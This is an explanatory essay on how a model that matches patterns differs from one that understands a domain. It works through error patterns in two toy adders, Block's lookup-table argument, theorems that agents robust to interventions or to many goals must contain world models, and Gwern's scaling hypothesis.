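# When a Statistical Model That Fails on a Few Cases Differs in Practice from One That Understands the Domain

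## What would separate a model that understands from one that matches patterns?

A statistical model learns a task from examples instead of rules written by people. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step until its answers fit the examples. Language models and newer weather forecasting models work this way. People have long disputed whether such a model understands its subject or only matches patterns, and the dispute continues because the models' record is uneven. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes two reactions to that record. One is to ask how a model could succeed at some tasks without understanding, and the other is to ask how it could fail at others if it understood anything.

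Pattern matching means answering a question based on how it resembles cases already seen, so surface details can change the answer. Its usual opposite is applying a general rule, a procedure that gives the right answer for every case in the domain, seen or unseen. The domain is the whole set of questions being considered, such as all sums of two four-digit numbers.

### Two adding systems

Suppose two systems add pairs of numbers between 0000 and 9999. The carrying adder uses the method taught in school, working from right to left, adding the digits in each column and carrying a one when they total ten or more. It writes a wrong digit in a random 0.9% of sums. The fragment adder uses a table of fragments, each three columns wide, and looks up each digit of the answer in the fragment that covers that column and the two to its right.

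Three columns are nearly always enough. An incoming carry changes whether a column passes on a carry only if the column's digits add up to exactly nine. The fragment adder therefore goes wrong only when a carry passes through two or more such columns in a row, because the column where the carry began is then outside the fragment. For example, it always gives 3,000 for 2,555 + 1,445, when the correct answer is 4,000.

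Two random digits add up to ten or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly nine with probability 0.1. The probability that a carry starts in a given column and crosses the next two is therefore 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045. Such a carry can start in two columns of a four-digit sum, so the total probability is 0.9%. Both adders are right the other 99.1% of the time. Over 100,000 random sums, each adder gets about 900 wrong, but both get the same sum wrong only about eight times, no more than expected by chance.

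*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) describes a real counterpart to the fragment adder, a small network trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. It did well except where carries cascade. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports 99% accuracy for that design and gives an example of its errors, 0901 as the answer to 555 + 446.

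### What the score leaves out

The 0.9% figure is an error rate, the fraction of cases a model gets wrong. It is measured on a stated distribution, which is how often each kind of case occurs. In the example, every pair of numbers is equally likely, and the error rate means little once some pairs become more likely than others.

Suppose a shop uses the adders to check its change. Customers pay with a note worth 10,000, so the price and change must add up to 10,000, and almost every sum sends a carry through two or three columns of nines. For 6,437 + 3,563, the fragment adder gives 9,000. This adder is right only when the price is a multiple of 100. If all prices from 1 to 9,999 are equally common, its error rate is 99%, while the carrying adder's is still 0.9%. A change between testing and use in how often each kind of case occurs is called a distribution shift. *The Lookahead Limitation*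 (2025) gives a milder example from work on language models. A shortcut that looks one column ahead gets the first digit of the answer right 97% of the time when adding two numbers, and 88% of the time when adding four.

Developers usually fit a model to training data and evaluate it on test data, which are examples it has not seen. Since both normally come from the same distribution, a good test score is evidence about further cases from that distribution and about little else. School exams seem to support broader conclusions about students. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand things in few and structured ways, so a handful of well-chosen questions catches nearly all misunderstandings. Nobody can guarantee that a model's misunderstandings are limited in the same way.

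Sums in which a carry crosses three columns make up 0.045% of random four-digit sums. They belong to the tail, the many kinds of cases that are each rare in the data. The tail is far larger in ordinary language than in addition. Inputs that are very rare in the training data or absent from it are called out-of-distribution. A model's residual failures are the cases it still gets wrong after training has made it right on nearly all the others. The fragment adder's residual failures are all in the tail.

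Training does little to remove errors on rare cases. It reduces the loss, which for language models is the average number of bits of surprise per character or token (a word or part of one). The surprise is one bit if the model gave what came next a probability of one half, and about ten bits if it gave it one in a thousand. Ten bits on one case in two thousand add only 0.005 bits to the average, so a model can have an excellent loss and still be badly wrong about a rare kind of case.

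### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

If each system is given 2,555 + 1,445 a thousand times, the carrying adder gets it wrong about nine times and the fragment adder gets it wrong every time. A failure is systematic if the model gets the case wrong on nearly every attempt, and sporadic if it does so on only some attempts. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) made much the same distinction between systematic "bugs" and sporadic "slips" in children's subtraction. Attributing a bug to a child meant predicting which problems the child would get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer.

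Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish the two kinds of model. To measure consistency, they run each task many times, take the success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over tasks. A high score on this measure is not enough to show understanding either. The fragment adder scores a perfect 1, because it always succeeds or always fails on a given sum, while the carrying adder scores 0.964.

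*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides error into bias (the model's typical answer is wrong) and variance (its answers vary), and reports the share that is variance. That share is 0 for the fragment adder and close to 1 for the carrying adder. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that the share is near 1 on any question where the model's most common answer is right, even if the model rarely gives a different one. This objection seems correct, so the measure describes the kind of error a model makes but not how often it makes errors.

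Another approach compares two systems case by case. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, define error consistency as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two systems agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong. With both adders at 99.1%, chance agreement is 0.991² + 0.009², or about 0.982. Observed agreement is the same, so κ is zero. Geirhos and his co-authors take zero to mean that two systems use different strategies, which is true of the adders. But two copies of the carrying adder would also score zero, since their slips fall independently. The inference needs errors that are mostly systematic.

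Stated confidence does not necessarily distinguish the two adders either. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If each adder reports 99% confidence in every answer, both are well calibrated on random sums. In the shop, the fragment adder would still report 99% confidence but be right 1% of the time.

A better test is to perturb the problem, either by changing its surface while keeping its answer or by changing one decisive detail while keeping its surface. The fragment adder gets 2,555 + 1,444 = 3,999 right. If the last digit of either number goes up by one, all four digits of the correct answer change, but the fragment adder changes only three.

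### Three things people mean by "understanding"

Much of the dispute comes from people using one word for different things.

The behavioural sense equates understanding with reliable behaviour across the whole domain. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define this precisely. A domain is a set of questions with a distribution over them and a score from 0 to 1 for each answer. A system understands the domain if its average score is above a pass mark, say 0.7, and its chance of giving a "ridiculous" answer, one that scores zero, is below a tiny threshold, say 0.001. The domain also includes natural rephrasings of its questions. The threshold for ridiculous answers is above zero partly because people who understand a subject still have occasional lapses. Philosophers commonly add "what if" questions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding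 in Large Language Models*, describe understanding as what lets someone cope with novel circumstances and make counterfactual predictions.

On this view, a system that understands should make few errors overall and should not err often in any part of the domain. The formal definition does not by itself distinguish the two adders, however. If every wrong sum scores zero, both miss the 0.001 threshold by the same margin, and both would pass at 0.01. The definition distinguishes them only if the distribution gives more weight to long carries. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow a distribution to reflect importance or difficulty, but the result then depends a good deal on who chooses the distribution.

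In the internal-model sense, a system understands a domain if it produces its answers using a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the domain's structure. In Freeborn's example, Tycho Brahe had accurate positions for Mars and could predict the next ones by interpolation, but Johannes Kepler understood more because he derived them from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Freeborn ties this to compression, because a model that has found real structure needs a shorter description than a list of the data. A full list of four-digit sums has 100 million entries, and the fragment adder's table has one million. The carrying procedure needs only 200, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, and on that scale the fragment adder is some way above rote memory.

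If one procedure produces every answer, a case's rarity should not by itself make an error more likely. Any errors should be either scattered slips or the result of a specific flaw in the model. A systematic failure therefore does not rule out a world model. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, leaves out relativity and is wrong wherever relativity matters. An absence of errors does not prove a world model either, since a table of all 100 million sums would make no errors.

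A real model may understand some of a domain and match patterns in the rest. Beckmann and Queloz review research on the internal workings of language models and conclude that the same model can contain both shallow heuristics and mechanisms that unify many facts under one principle. The philosopher Ben Levinstein makes a similar point in *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, where he describes models as combining partial hypotheses about how some components of the world work with cruder shortcuts. Such a model's errors would probably be concentrated in the cases where it relies on the shortcuts.

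In the extra-ingredient sense, understanding requires something beyond behaviour and internal structure. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report the view that language models cannot understand because they have no experience of the world. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the missing ingredient lies in human practice. It calls a world model "a representation without a practice" and argues that no enrichment of the model could bring it nearer to meaning.

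*Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) isolates this sense of understanding by imagining a chatbot, Z, that excels at every test anyone will ever devise but supposedly has no subjective experience. People who say Z understands hold a behavioural view, while those who disagree also require consciousness. No test result could settle the matter for the second group, because Z passes every test by stipulation. One reply is that Z could not exist, since excelling at everything requires consciousness. In that case, a model without consciousness would make errors, and behavioural tests would find them.

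The same sorting applies to "grasp". In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) consider a computer built of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. A model that tracked every domino could explain that one stays standing when the input is 641 because no neighbour knocks it over, but it would miss the real explanation, that 641 is prime. They also argue that understanding a proof takes more than checking each step, because it includes being able to pick out the key step and outline the strategy. These are good objections to equating understanding with a world model. But a system can pick out the key step well or badly, so an examiner can ask for it, and it belongs with the "what if" questions of the behavioural sense. If some part of grasp never affects an answer, no test could detect it.

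### The thesis

The thesis examined here is that a model that seems to understand a domain and one that matches patterns may differ only in which cases they get wrong, how regularly, and under what conditions.

A full record of a system's right and wrong answers, over every possible input, would describe everything a user could encounter in it. A test samples that record, mostly from the inputs its distribution makes likely. The two adders differ on fewer than 2% of random sums, but that is enough to make one of them useless in the shop.

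Leyton-Brown and Shoham would presumably accept the thesis but remove the word "apparent", because they think a concept has no content beyond its observable consequences. People who think understanding requires an extra ingredient would say the thesis leaves that ingredient out. A harder objection comes from the internal-model view, which treats the pattern of errors as a symptom of the underlying mechanism. Someone who knows that the fragments are three columns wide can predict the failure in the shop without testing a single sum, while someone who has only the test results can't predict it.

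The contrast between understanding and pattern matching is itself open to doubt. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) took a sports story published that day, replaced most of its content words with nonsense strings, and asked a language model to translate it. The model correctly restored "88 receptions for 884 yards" from "88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Almost none of the original vocabulary was left to match, so the model must have relied on structural resemblance. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of real intelligence, not an alternative to it. The model recovered what sports stories have in common but missed some details specific to this one, naming the wrong teams and turning seven years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth".

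## Could a system with no understanding make no errors at all?

The carrying adder and the fragment adder differ in which sums they get wrong, but a system that makes no errors can't be compared this way. If a system with no understanding could make no errors on any distribution, its answers would never show that it lacked understanding, and understanding would have to be something more than reliable behaviour.

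### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block described such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else.

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in that time. A large team could in principle list them all and keep every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker replies sensibly. Block's machine stores the strings they keep. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.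 When the judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with the three sentences typed so far, picks one and types its fourth, and so on for the rest of the hour.

If the team has done its job, the machine replies sensibly to everything. Neither a distribution shift nor a perturbation test would make it fail, because the list already covers every question anyone could type. Block nevertheless said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had thought of every reply beforehand. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called psychologism.

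Block did not think a machine had to work the way people do to be intelligent. He thought that Martians who behaved like humans but processed information quite differently would still be intelligent. He claimed only that at least one way of producing behaviour, a very simple search through an enormous memory, rules out intelligence. He said a machine that works this way lacks "richness" of processing, but admitted that he could not say much about what that richness is. He also extended the argument beyond conversation. If sense organs pass on only a finite number of distinct signals, programmers could list every sequence of those signals too, and a robot could then act as sensibly as a person in any situation.

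One objection is that the machine runs out of strings when the hour ends. Block answered that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a Turing test lasting five hundred years. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, not its processing. Block conceded that he had not shown that the machine could match all the responses of a real person, which leaves some room for this reply. He thought programmers could close the gap by working out what one particular person, his Aunt Bertha, would say to everything. If they did, it is hard to see what would still be wrong with the machine's behaviour.

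John Searle's Chinese room argument, published a year earlier, is meant to cover every program, however it works, while Block's covers only programs that work somewhat like his machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was attacking the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He imagined himself in a room, following a book of instructions for answering Chinese messages with Chinese characters. Readers outside think a native speaker wrote the replies, but Searle understands no Chinese. A common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle and the book together understand it. Searle responded that he could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Block thought that some systems built like Searle's room would be intelligent.

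### Why the table does not fit in the world

In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque replied to Searle that everything depends on the book. Since nobody knows what a book for Chinese would look like, he replaced Chinese with arithmetic. In his version, a person who cannot add is given a page of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum.

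In Levesque's first version, the person looks up the answer in a book. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. That makes (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, though the usual estimate for the observable universe is nearer 10⁸⁰. Even on his figure, every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A shorter book with 10²⁰ entries, about the most he thought engineers could store, would have the answer for only one page of numbers in 10¹⁸⁰.

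A different book that does fit is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises it has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. He also considers a person with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, who uses it twenty times and handles the carries by hand. He counts this as addition too, in base ten billion instead of base ten. But a person who used the device once, to add a single pair, would only be looking up the answer. Levesque claims that this kind of faking works only for short tasks.

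The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), but his depends on how fast the table grows, not on its size at any one length. A lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from at each turn, so each extra sentence multiplies the number of strings by 10¹⁵. The resources that a practical program needs grow only polynomially, which means that doubling the length multiplies them by a fixed factor, such as two or four. With Levesque's pamphlet, for example, twice as many digits take about twice as many steps. Aaronson points out that using this argument to answer Searle has an odd consequence. Of two programs that give identical answers, the compact one would understand and the exponentially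 large one would not, because of the difference in size. He finds the idea attractive but does not endorse it.

The argument from size is strongest when the error rate has to be exactly zero. A full table for adding two ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰ entries. The fragment adder's table of one million entries, applied unchanged to these numbers, would still get about 96% of random sums right. Widening the fragments from three columns to four takes 100 million entries and raises this to about 99.7%. Each further column makes the table a hundred times larger and removes roughly nine-tenths of the remaining errors, but only the full table removes them all. Levesque argues that a system that can't look up the whole answer must take the numbers apart and combine the results, and that doing so amounts to adding. The fragment adder takes the numbers apart and is nearly always right, yet it does not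 follow the rule for carrying, so his conclusion holds only for systems that are always right.

Block made a similar point about conversation. People misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could manage with a small set of stored conversations and some tricks.

### What the argument from size concedes

The argument from size rules out the table in practice but not in principle. Block anticipated this. Assuming 10¹⁵ possible sentences per turn and a hundred sentences in an hour, he counted 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. A variant he described, which stores one reply to each of the judge's remarks, would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰, which is no more feasible. But he said the machine only had to be logically possible. His opponents were defining intelligence, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

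They could redefine intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without needing exponentially growing resources. Block answered that the condition about resources is about what goes on inside the system, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. That seems right. Levesque agrees that a person using the enormous book would not be adding. He and Block disagree mainly about whether it matters that the book can't exist.

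If a system with limited storage answers every question in a huge domain correctly, it cannot be looking the answers up. To conclude this about a real system, we also need to know how much it can store, which can't be determined from its answers alone.

### What an agent must learn to cope with interventions

Researchers have more recently studied what information a system must have if it makes few serious mistakes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent, meaning any system that makes decisions in pursuit of some measure of success, called utility. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, and an agent's regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus the expected utility of its own. Zero regret means that no policy would do better on average, though individual decisions can still turn out badly by chance.

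They prove that an agent with low regret under a wide enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, and how strongly. The shifts are interventions, which change a variable from outside, for example by holding it at a fixed value. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The agent's regret is low under every intervention that changes a variable by a fixed rule, without regard to the other variables, and under every random mixture of these interventions. This includes interventions on variables that the agent cannot observe.
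- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. Since this makes its task easier, whatever knowledge it needs here it would also need if it did not know.
- Its decision has no effect on the variables that determine its success, apart from being one of the things that utility depends on. Diagnosis and prediction usually fit this description, but controlling a robot does not.
- No single decision is best in every state of the environment. Otherwise the agent could always make that decision and would need to know nothing.

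A small example shows why interventions matter. Two panels each have a red light and a green light. On both panels, each light is on half the time, and the two lights match 90% of the time. The red light affects the green one on the first panel, and the green light affects the red one on the second. Nothing else affects either light. The table gives the probability that the green light is on.

| Situation | Red drives green | Green drives red |
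|---|---|---|
| Red happens to be on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Red happens to be off | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Someone forces red on | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Someone forces red off | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent sees only the red light. It can take a sure payment of 0.7, or a bet that pays 1 if the green light is on. If nobody interferes, the best policy on either panel is to bet when red is on and take the payment when it is off. Agents with the right and wrong causal models both have zero regret in this case. When someone forces red on, betting is worth 0.9 on the first panel and 0.5 on the second, so the wrong model costs the agent 0.2 on either panel.

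The proof reverses this reasoning, deriving the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an experimenter always forces red on in the first panel, and forces green off with probability 1 − q. The bet is then worth 0.9q, and a perfect agent switches from the payment to the bet when q passes 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. An observer who knows the payoffs and sees this switch can calculate that the probability of green was 0.9. On the second panel, the experimenter forces green on instead of off, so the bet is worth 1 − 0.5q. The agent switches at q = 0.6, which implies that the probability of green was 0.5. Repeating the procedure with red forced off shows that red affects green on the first panel only. In larger environments, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect utility, then find their causes, and continue back through the network.

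If the agent is only nearly perfect, the switching point is less exact. With a regret of up to 0.01, the agent on the first panel could switch at any q between about 0.77 and 0.79, and the observer's estimate would lie between 0.89 and 0.91. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. The recovered model may omit weak causal links. If the observer allows a regret of 0.2, either choice is acceptable when someone forces red on, so the observer can no longer tell the panels apart with this test. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer kinds of intervention must still know something about causes, though less than the full model.

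They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. But an agent cannot always learn the model. Watching the two lights would never reveal which one controls the other, so an agent trained only on those observations could not be relied on after an intervention, however good its test score.

### What an agent must learn to reach many goals

A second result keeps the environment the same and varies the goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to a next state with some fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. Regret is now measured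 as a proportion, so the agent has a maximum failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

They prove that the policy of any such agent determines the probability P of every transition in the environment, with an error no greater than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticking door, which opens 30% of the time. The robot can choose as its goal either that the door opens at most r times in 100 pushes or that it opens more than r times. A perfect agent chooses the second goal when r is small and switches to the first when r reaches about 30, the median number of openings. Dividing the switching point by 100 gives the probability that the door opens, to within about 0.01. By repeating this for every state and action, an observer can reconstruct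 all the transition probabilities without looking inside the agent.

The formula gives a weaker guarantee for rare events. For goals up to 101 sub-goals deep and a failure rate of 10%, it guarantees the door's 30% to within about 7 percentage points. If one push in a thousand breaks the hinge, the error bound is almost five times the probability itself, so an agent that met the standard might have learned nothing about broken hinges. Guaranteeing the 30% figure to within a tenth of its value requires goals about 520 sub-goals deep, and the same relative precision for the hinge requires about 220,000. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn every low-probability transition.

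Agents that care only about the next step need no such model. A second theorem in the paper shows that even when their policies are perfect, we can't infer anything definite about the transition probabilities from them. To choose the best next action, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny, and the average error can be low even when the errors on a few transitions are large.

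An agent also needs less knowledge to cope with new goals than to cope with interventions. If two variables change together at each step, the agent can plan using their joint behaviour without knowing which one influences the other, but it needs to know this to cope with interventions on either variable.

### Extensions to average performance

Both theorems assume that the agent does well on every case in some large set, and real systems rarely do. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces this assumption with a limit on average regret over a stated set of test goals, and allows the agent to choose at random. The argument again relies on either-or bets. If one option succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, always choosing the worse one loses 75% of the achievable success. An agent whose regret on that bet is 3% therefore chooses wrongly at most 4% of the time.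 If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, always choosing wrongly loses less than 4%, so low regret is almost no evidence of whether the agent can tell the options apart.

Nayebi also covers partially observed environments, which Richens and colleagues had left open. In these environments, two histories can end in the same observation but require different predictions, so an agent cannot always rely on what it currently observes. An agent with low average regret on tests where the difference matters must distinguish such histories in its memory. Low average regret does not in general allow an observer to recover the hidden workings of the environment. Nayebi notes that other extensions from 2026 still assume either fully observed environments or fully observed goals.

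A perfect agent's policy can reveal what happens after an intervention but not, in general, what would have happened in the same instance if the agent had acted differently. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The recovery rates are the same in both cases, so a decision-maker can have zero regret without knowing which is true. Beckmann and Queloz counted counterfactual predictions as part of understanding, so by their standard these theorems do not establish understanding even for a perfect agent.

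### Do the theorems answer Block?

The theorem holds even for an agent that only looks up its actions in a table. If the table listed the best action for every goal and every history up to some enormous length, the agent would have zero regret on all the goals it covered. If those goals were deep enough, an observer could recover an accurate model of the environment from the agent's choices, by the same procedure that works for the robot and the door.

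Richens and colleagues use "world model" in a weaker sense than the internal-model view of understanding does. They mean an approximation of the transition probabilities that someone can work out from the agent's policy. They say they have not shown that the agent uses this model to plan, or anything deeper about what it knows. Similarly, someone who studied a full table of four-digit sums could work out the rule for carrying, even though the table doesn't use that rule to give its answers. Finding out whether a real system uses such a model requires other methods, such as looking for maps inside route-finding networks.

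Richens and Everitt come closer to a claim about understanding. They write that there is no robust control without "understanding", by which they mean learning a causal model of the system. By that definition, a complete enough table understands, but Block would reject the definition. The theorems are therefore about information rather than mind. They show that a system can't cope with everything if its policy contains no information about how its environment works. Block never claimed that it could, since the programmers in his example put all the information into the list themselves.

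The theorems support a stronger conclusion when combined with the argument from size. An agent with very low regret across a huge domain must have information about the domain's structure, and an agent of realistic size has no room to store that information as a list of replies, so it must store it more compactly. This does not prove that the agent has Block's "richness", but it rules out the one mechanism he was confident lacked it. The combined argument is weaker if the agent still fails in some cases, because an agent can ignore a transition that is rare enough, or a distinction that has little enough effect on performance, and still keep its regret low.

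## Why might the last few errors be the ones that need understanding?

A language model can predict a rare kind of sentence badly and still have a low loss. How much this matters depends on what the rare sentences contain. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that predicting them takes most of what people call intelligence. He wrote soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next piece of text from the internet.

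### What remains after the easy predictions

An untrained model assigns equal probability to all 256 values of a byte, the unit of storage that holds one character, so its prediction loss is 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare reduces the loss to about 5 bits, and each later stage reduces it by less than the one before. The figures below are Gwern's rough illustrations of these stages.

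| What the model has learned | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Words, spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to make sense | about 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |

One estimate of human performance is about 0.7 bits per character, though Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3. A model that approaches that level has already made the gains available from spelling and word association. Its remaining errors include whether ice cream melts or freezes in a freezer, whether a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead, and what a dozen scheming dinner guests want from one another. Getting these right requires logic, an understanding of causality and some knowledge of people.

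Critics of AI often say that only real generalisation and reasoning can deal with the rare cases in a task such as driving. Gwern accepted the premise but concluded that, if the critics are right, a model that does handle those cases must have learned to generalise and reason.

The inference is valid, but it persuades only someone who accepts the premise. Block's machine handles even the rarest turns in an hour's conversation by looking up its replies, so the premise needs something like the argument from size. In Gwern's version, a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a procedure for addition would occupy, so memorising is easier at first. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and with enough examples the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them. This rules out a full table, but the fragment adder shows that a compact set of shortcuts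 can also persist through many examples.

### One bit in seventy-three characters

Gwern's best-known example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." Suppose two models predict every other word equally well, but one can't tell which pronoun goes with Janelle and gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each, while the other gives "she" a probability of one. The first model's loss on "she" is one bit, and the second's is zero. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, not counting the full stop, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character. Gwern gave it as under 0.02.

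The difference is even smaller over a whole text. If one in ten sentences of this length contains such a choice, a model that can't tell which pronoun is right loses about 0.0014 bits more per character, which is 0.14% of the total for a model with a loss of 1 bit per character. Yet it would get half of these choices wrong, and every reader would notice. Gwern estimated that errors such as a dead character coming back to life add less than 0.0001 bits per character.

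He compared this with human lives. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, and people differ mainly in rare decisions, where one mistake among millions of choices can put someone in prison. He concluded that the last bits are the "deepest" because they require the most intelligence.

Whether the last few errors need understanding depends on what those errors are, which the size of the loss alone doesn't show. A one-bit reduction in loss counts the same whether it comes from predicting a pronoun or from remembering how a minor politician spelled his surname. If one model's loss is 0.014 bits lower than another's, the better model may have learned to keep track of people, or it may have learned more surnames.

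### Gwern's doubts, then and now

Gwern called the argument "logically impeccable" but said he had never found it convincing before GPT-3. A perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but nobody had shown that training would get close to one. Training might need more text than exists, and the models might be far too small or have a design that could not form abstractions. They might also use all their capacity on surface detail and ever more facts. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles could be overcome, and in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) he judged that the hypothesis was holding up.

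The critical LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* discusses the gap between perfect prediction and the prediction that people can afford. It argues that enthusiasts needed a reason to expect the next affordable increase in size to make models noticeably more intelligent. They pointed to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which is a striking but single data point. In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that size alone had stopped being enough by 2024, and that the biggest advances since have come from training models to reason and from better reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. If he is right, developers have been fixing some of the models' remaining failures by means other than making them predict text more accurately.

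By 2026, Gwern was asking in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* why language models still generalise worse than people. One puzzle he raises is that even GPT-2 seems to have predicted the next token better than people, as measured by average surprise, yet did far worse at almost everything else. This seems to conflict with his 2020 essay, where he asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted every string as well as a person. But GPT-2 matched people only on average, not on every string. He suspects that people predict the important tokens better, which a plain average would hide.

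Gwern's explanation is that training settles on the nearest solution that lowers the loss, usually a mixture of memorised text and statistical shortcuts. He does not regard the shortcuts as cheating, because they also work on new text from the same source, but they are not the underlying procedure and fail on text too unlike the training data. He still thinks an overwhelming number of rare cases could force a model to learn the right procedure, though the amount of data required might be impractically large.

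He proposes training a model with perhaps 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on a small and very varied set of texts. Developers would repeatedly make the training steps very large, to push the model out of solutions based on memory. He hopes this would cause large-scale grokking, in which a network that has memorised its examples later learns the rule behind them.

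Gwern would first try the idea on arithmetic, scoring models only on the hardest 0.1% of problems. On ordinary problems, a model that had mostly learned real arithmetic might do worse than one that had memorised as much as possible. For example, if the carrying adder got 2% of sums wrong instead of 0.9%, it would do worse than the fragment adder on random sums but still be far better in the shop.

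There is little evidence so far. Goedecke points to BabyLM, a yearly contest to train a good model on very little text, which has produced no sudden leap in generalisation in four years. An experiment with a nine-billion-parameter model on limited data found none either. He expects Gwern to answer that these models were far too small, and he doubts that any laboratory has tried the proposal at full size. Many of the failures Gwern tries to explain come from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

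### Why errors shrink slowly

Whatever the last errors consist of, they take a long time to remove. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. It learns the most frequently used skills first, because those reduce the loss most. They also suppose that frequency of use falls as a power of rank, so that the share of cases that use the k-th skill is

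p_k ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number that depends on the data.

If each case needs one skill, and every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the cases that use it, then the loss still to be removed after n skills is proportional to the combined frequency of all the remaining ones. Adding up k^−(α+1) over every rank beyond n gives

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α.

Here L_∞ is the loss of a model with every skill. It is above zero if even such a model cannot predict text perfectly.

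When α is 0.5, cutting the remaining loss tenfold requires a hundred times as many skills. After a model learns 100 skills, about 8% of cases still need a skill it lacks, and after 10,000 skills, about 0.8% do. One case in 2,600 uses the hundredth skill, but only one in 2.6 million uses the ten-thousandth. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the tenfold cut requires a thousand times as much data.

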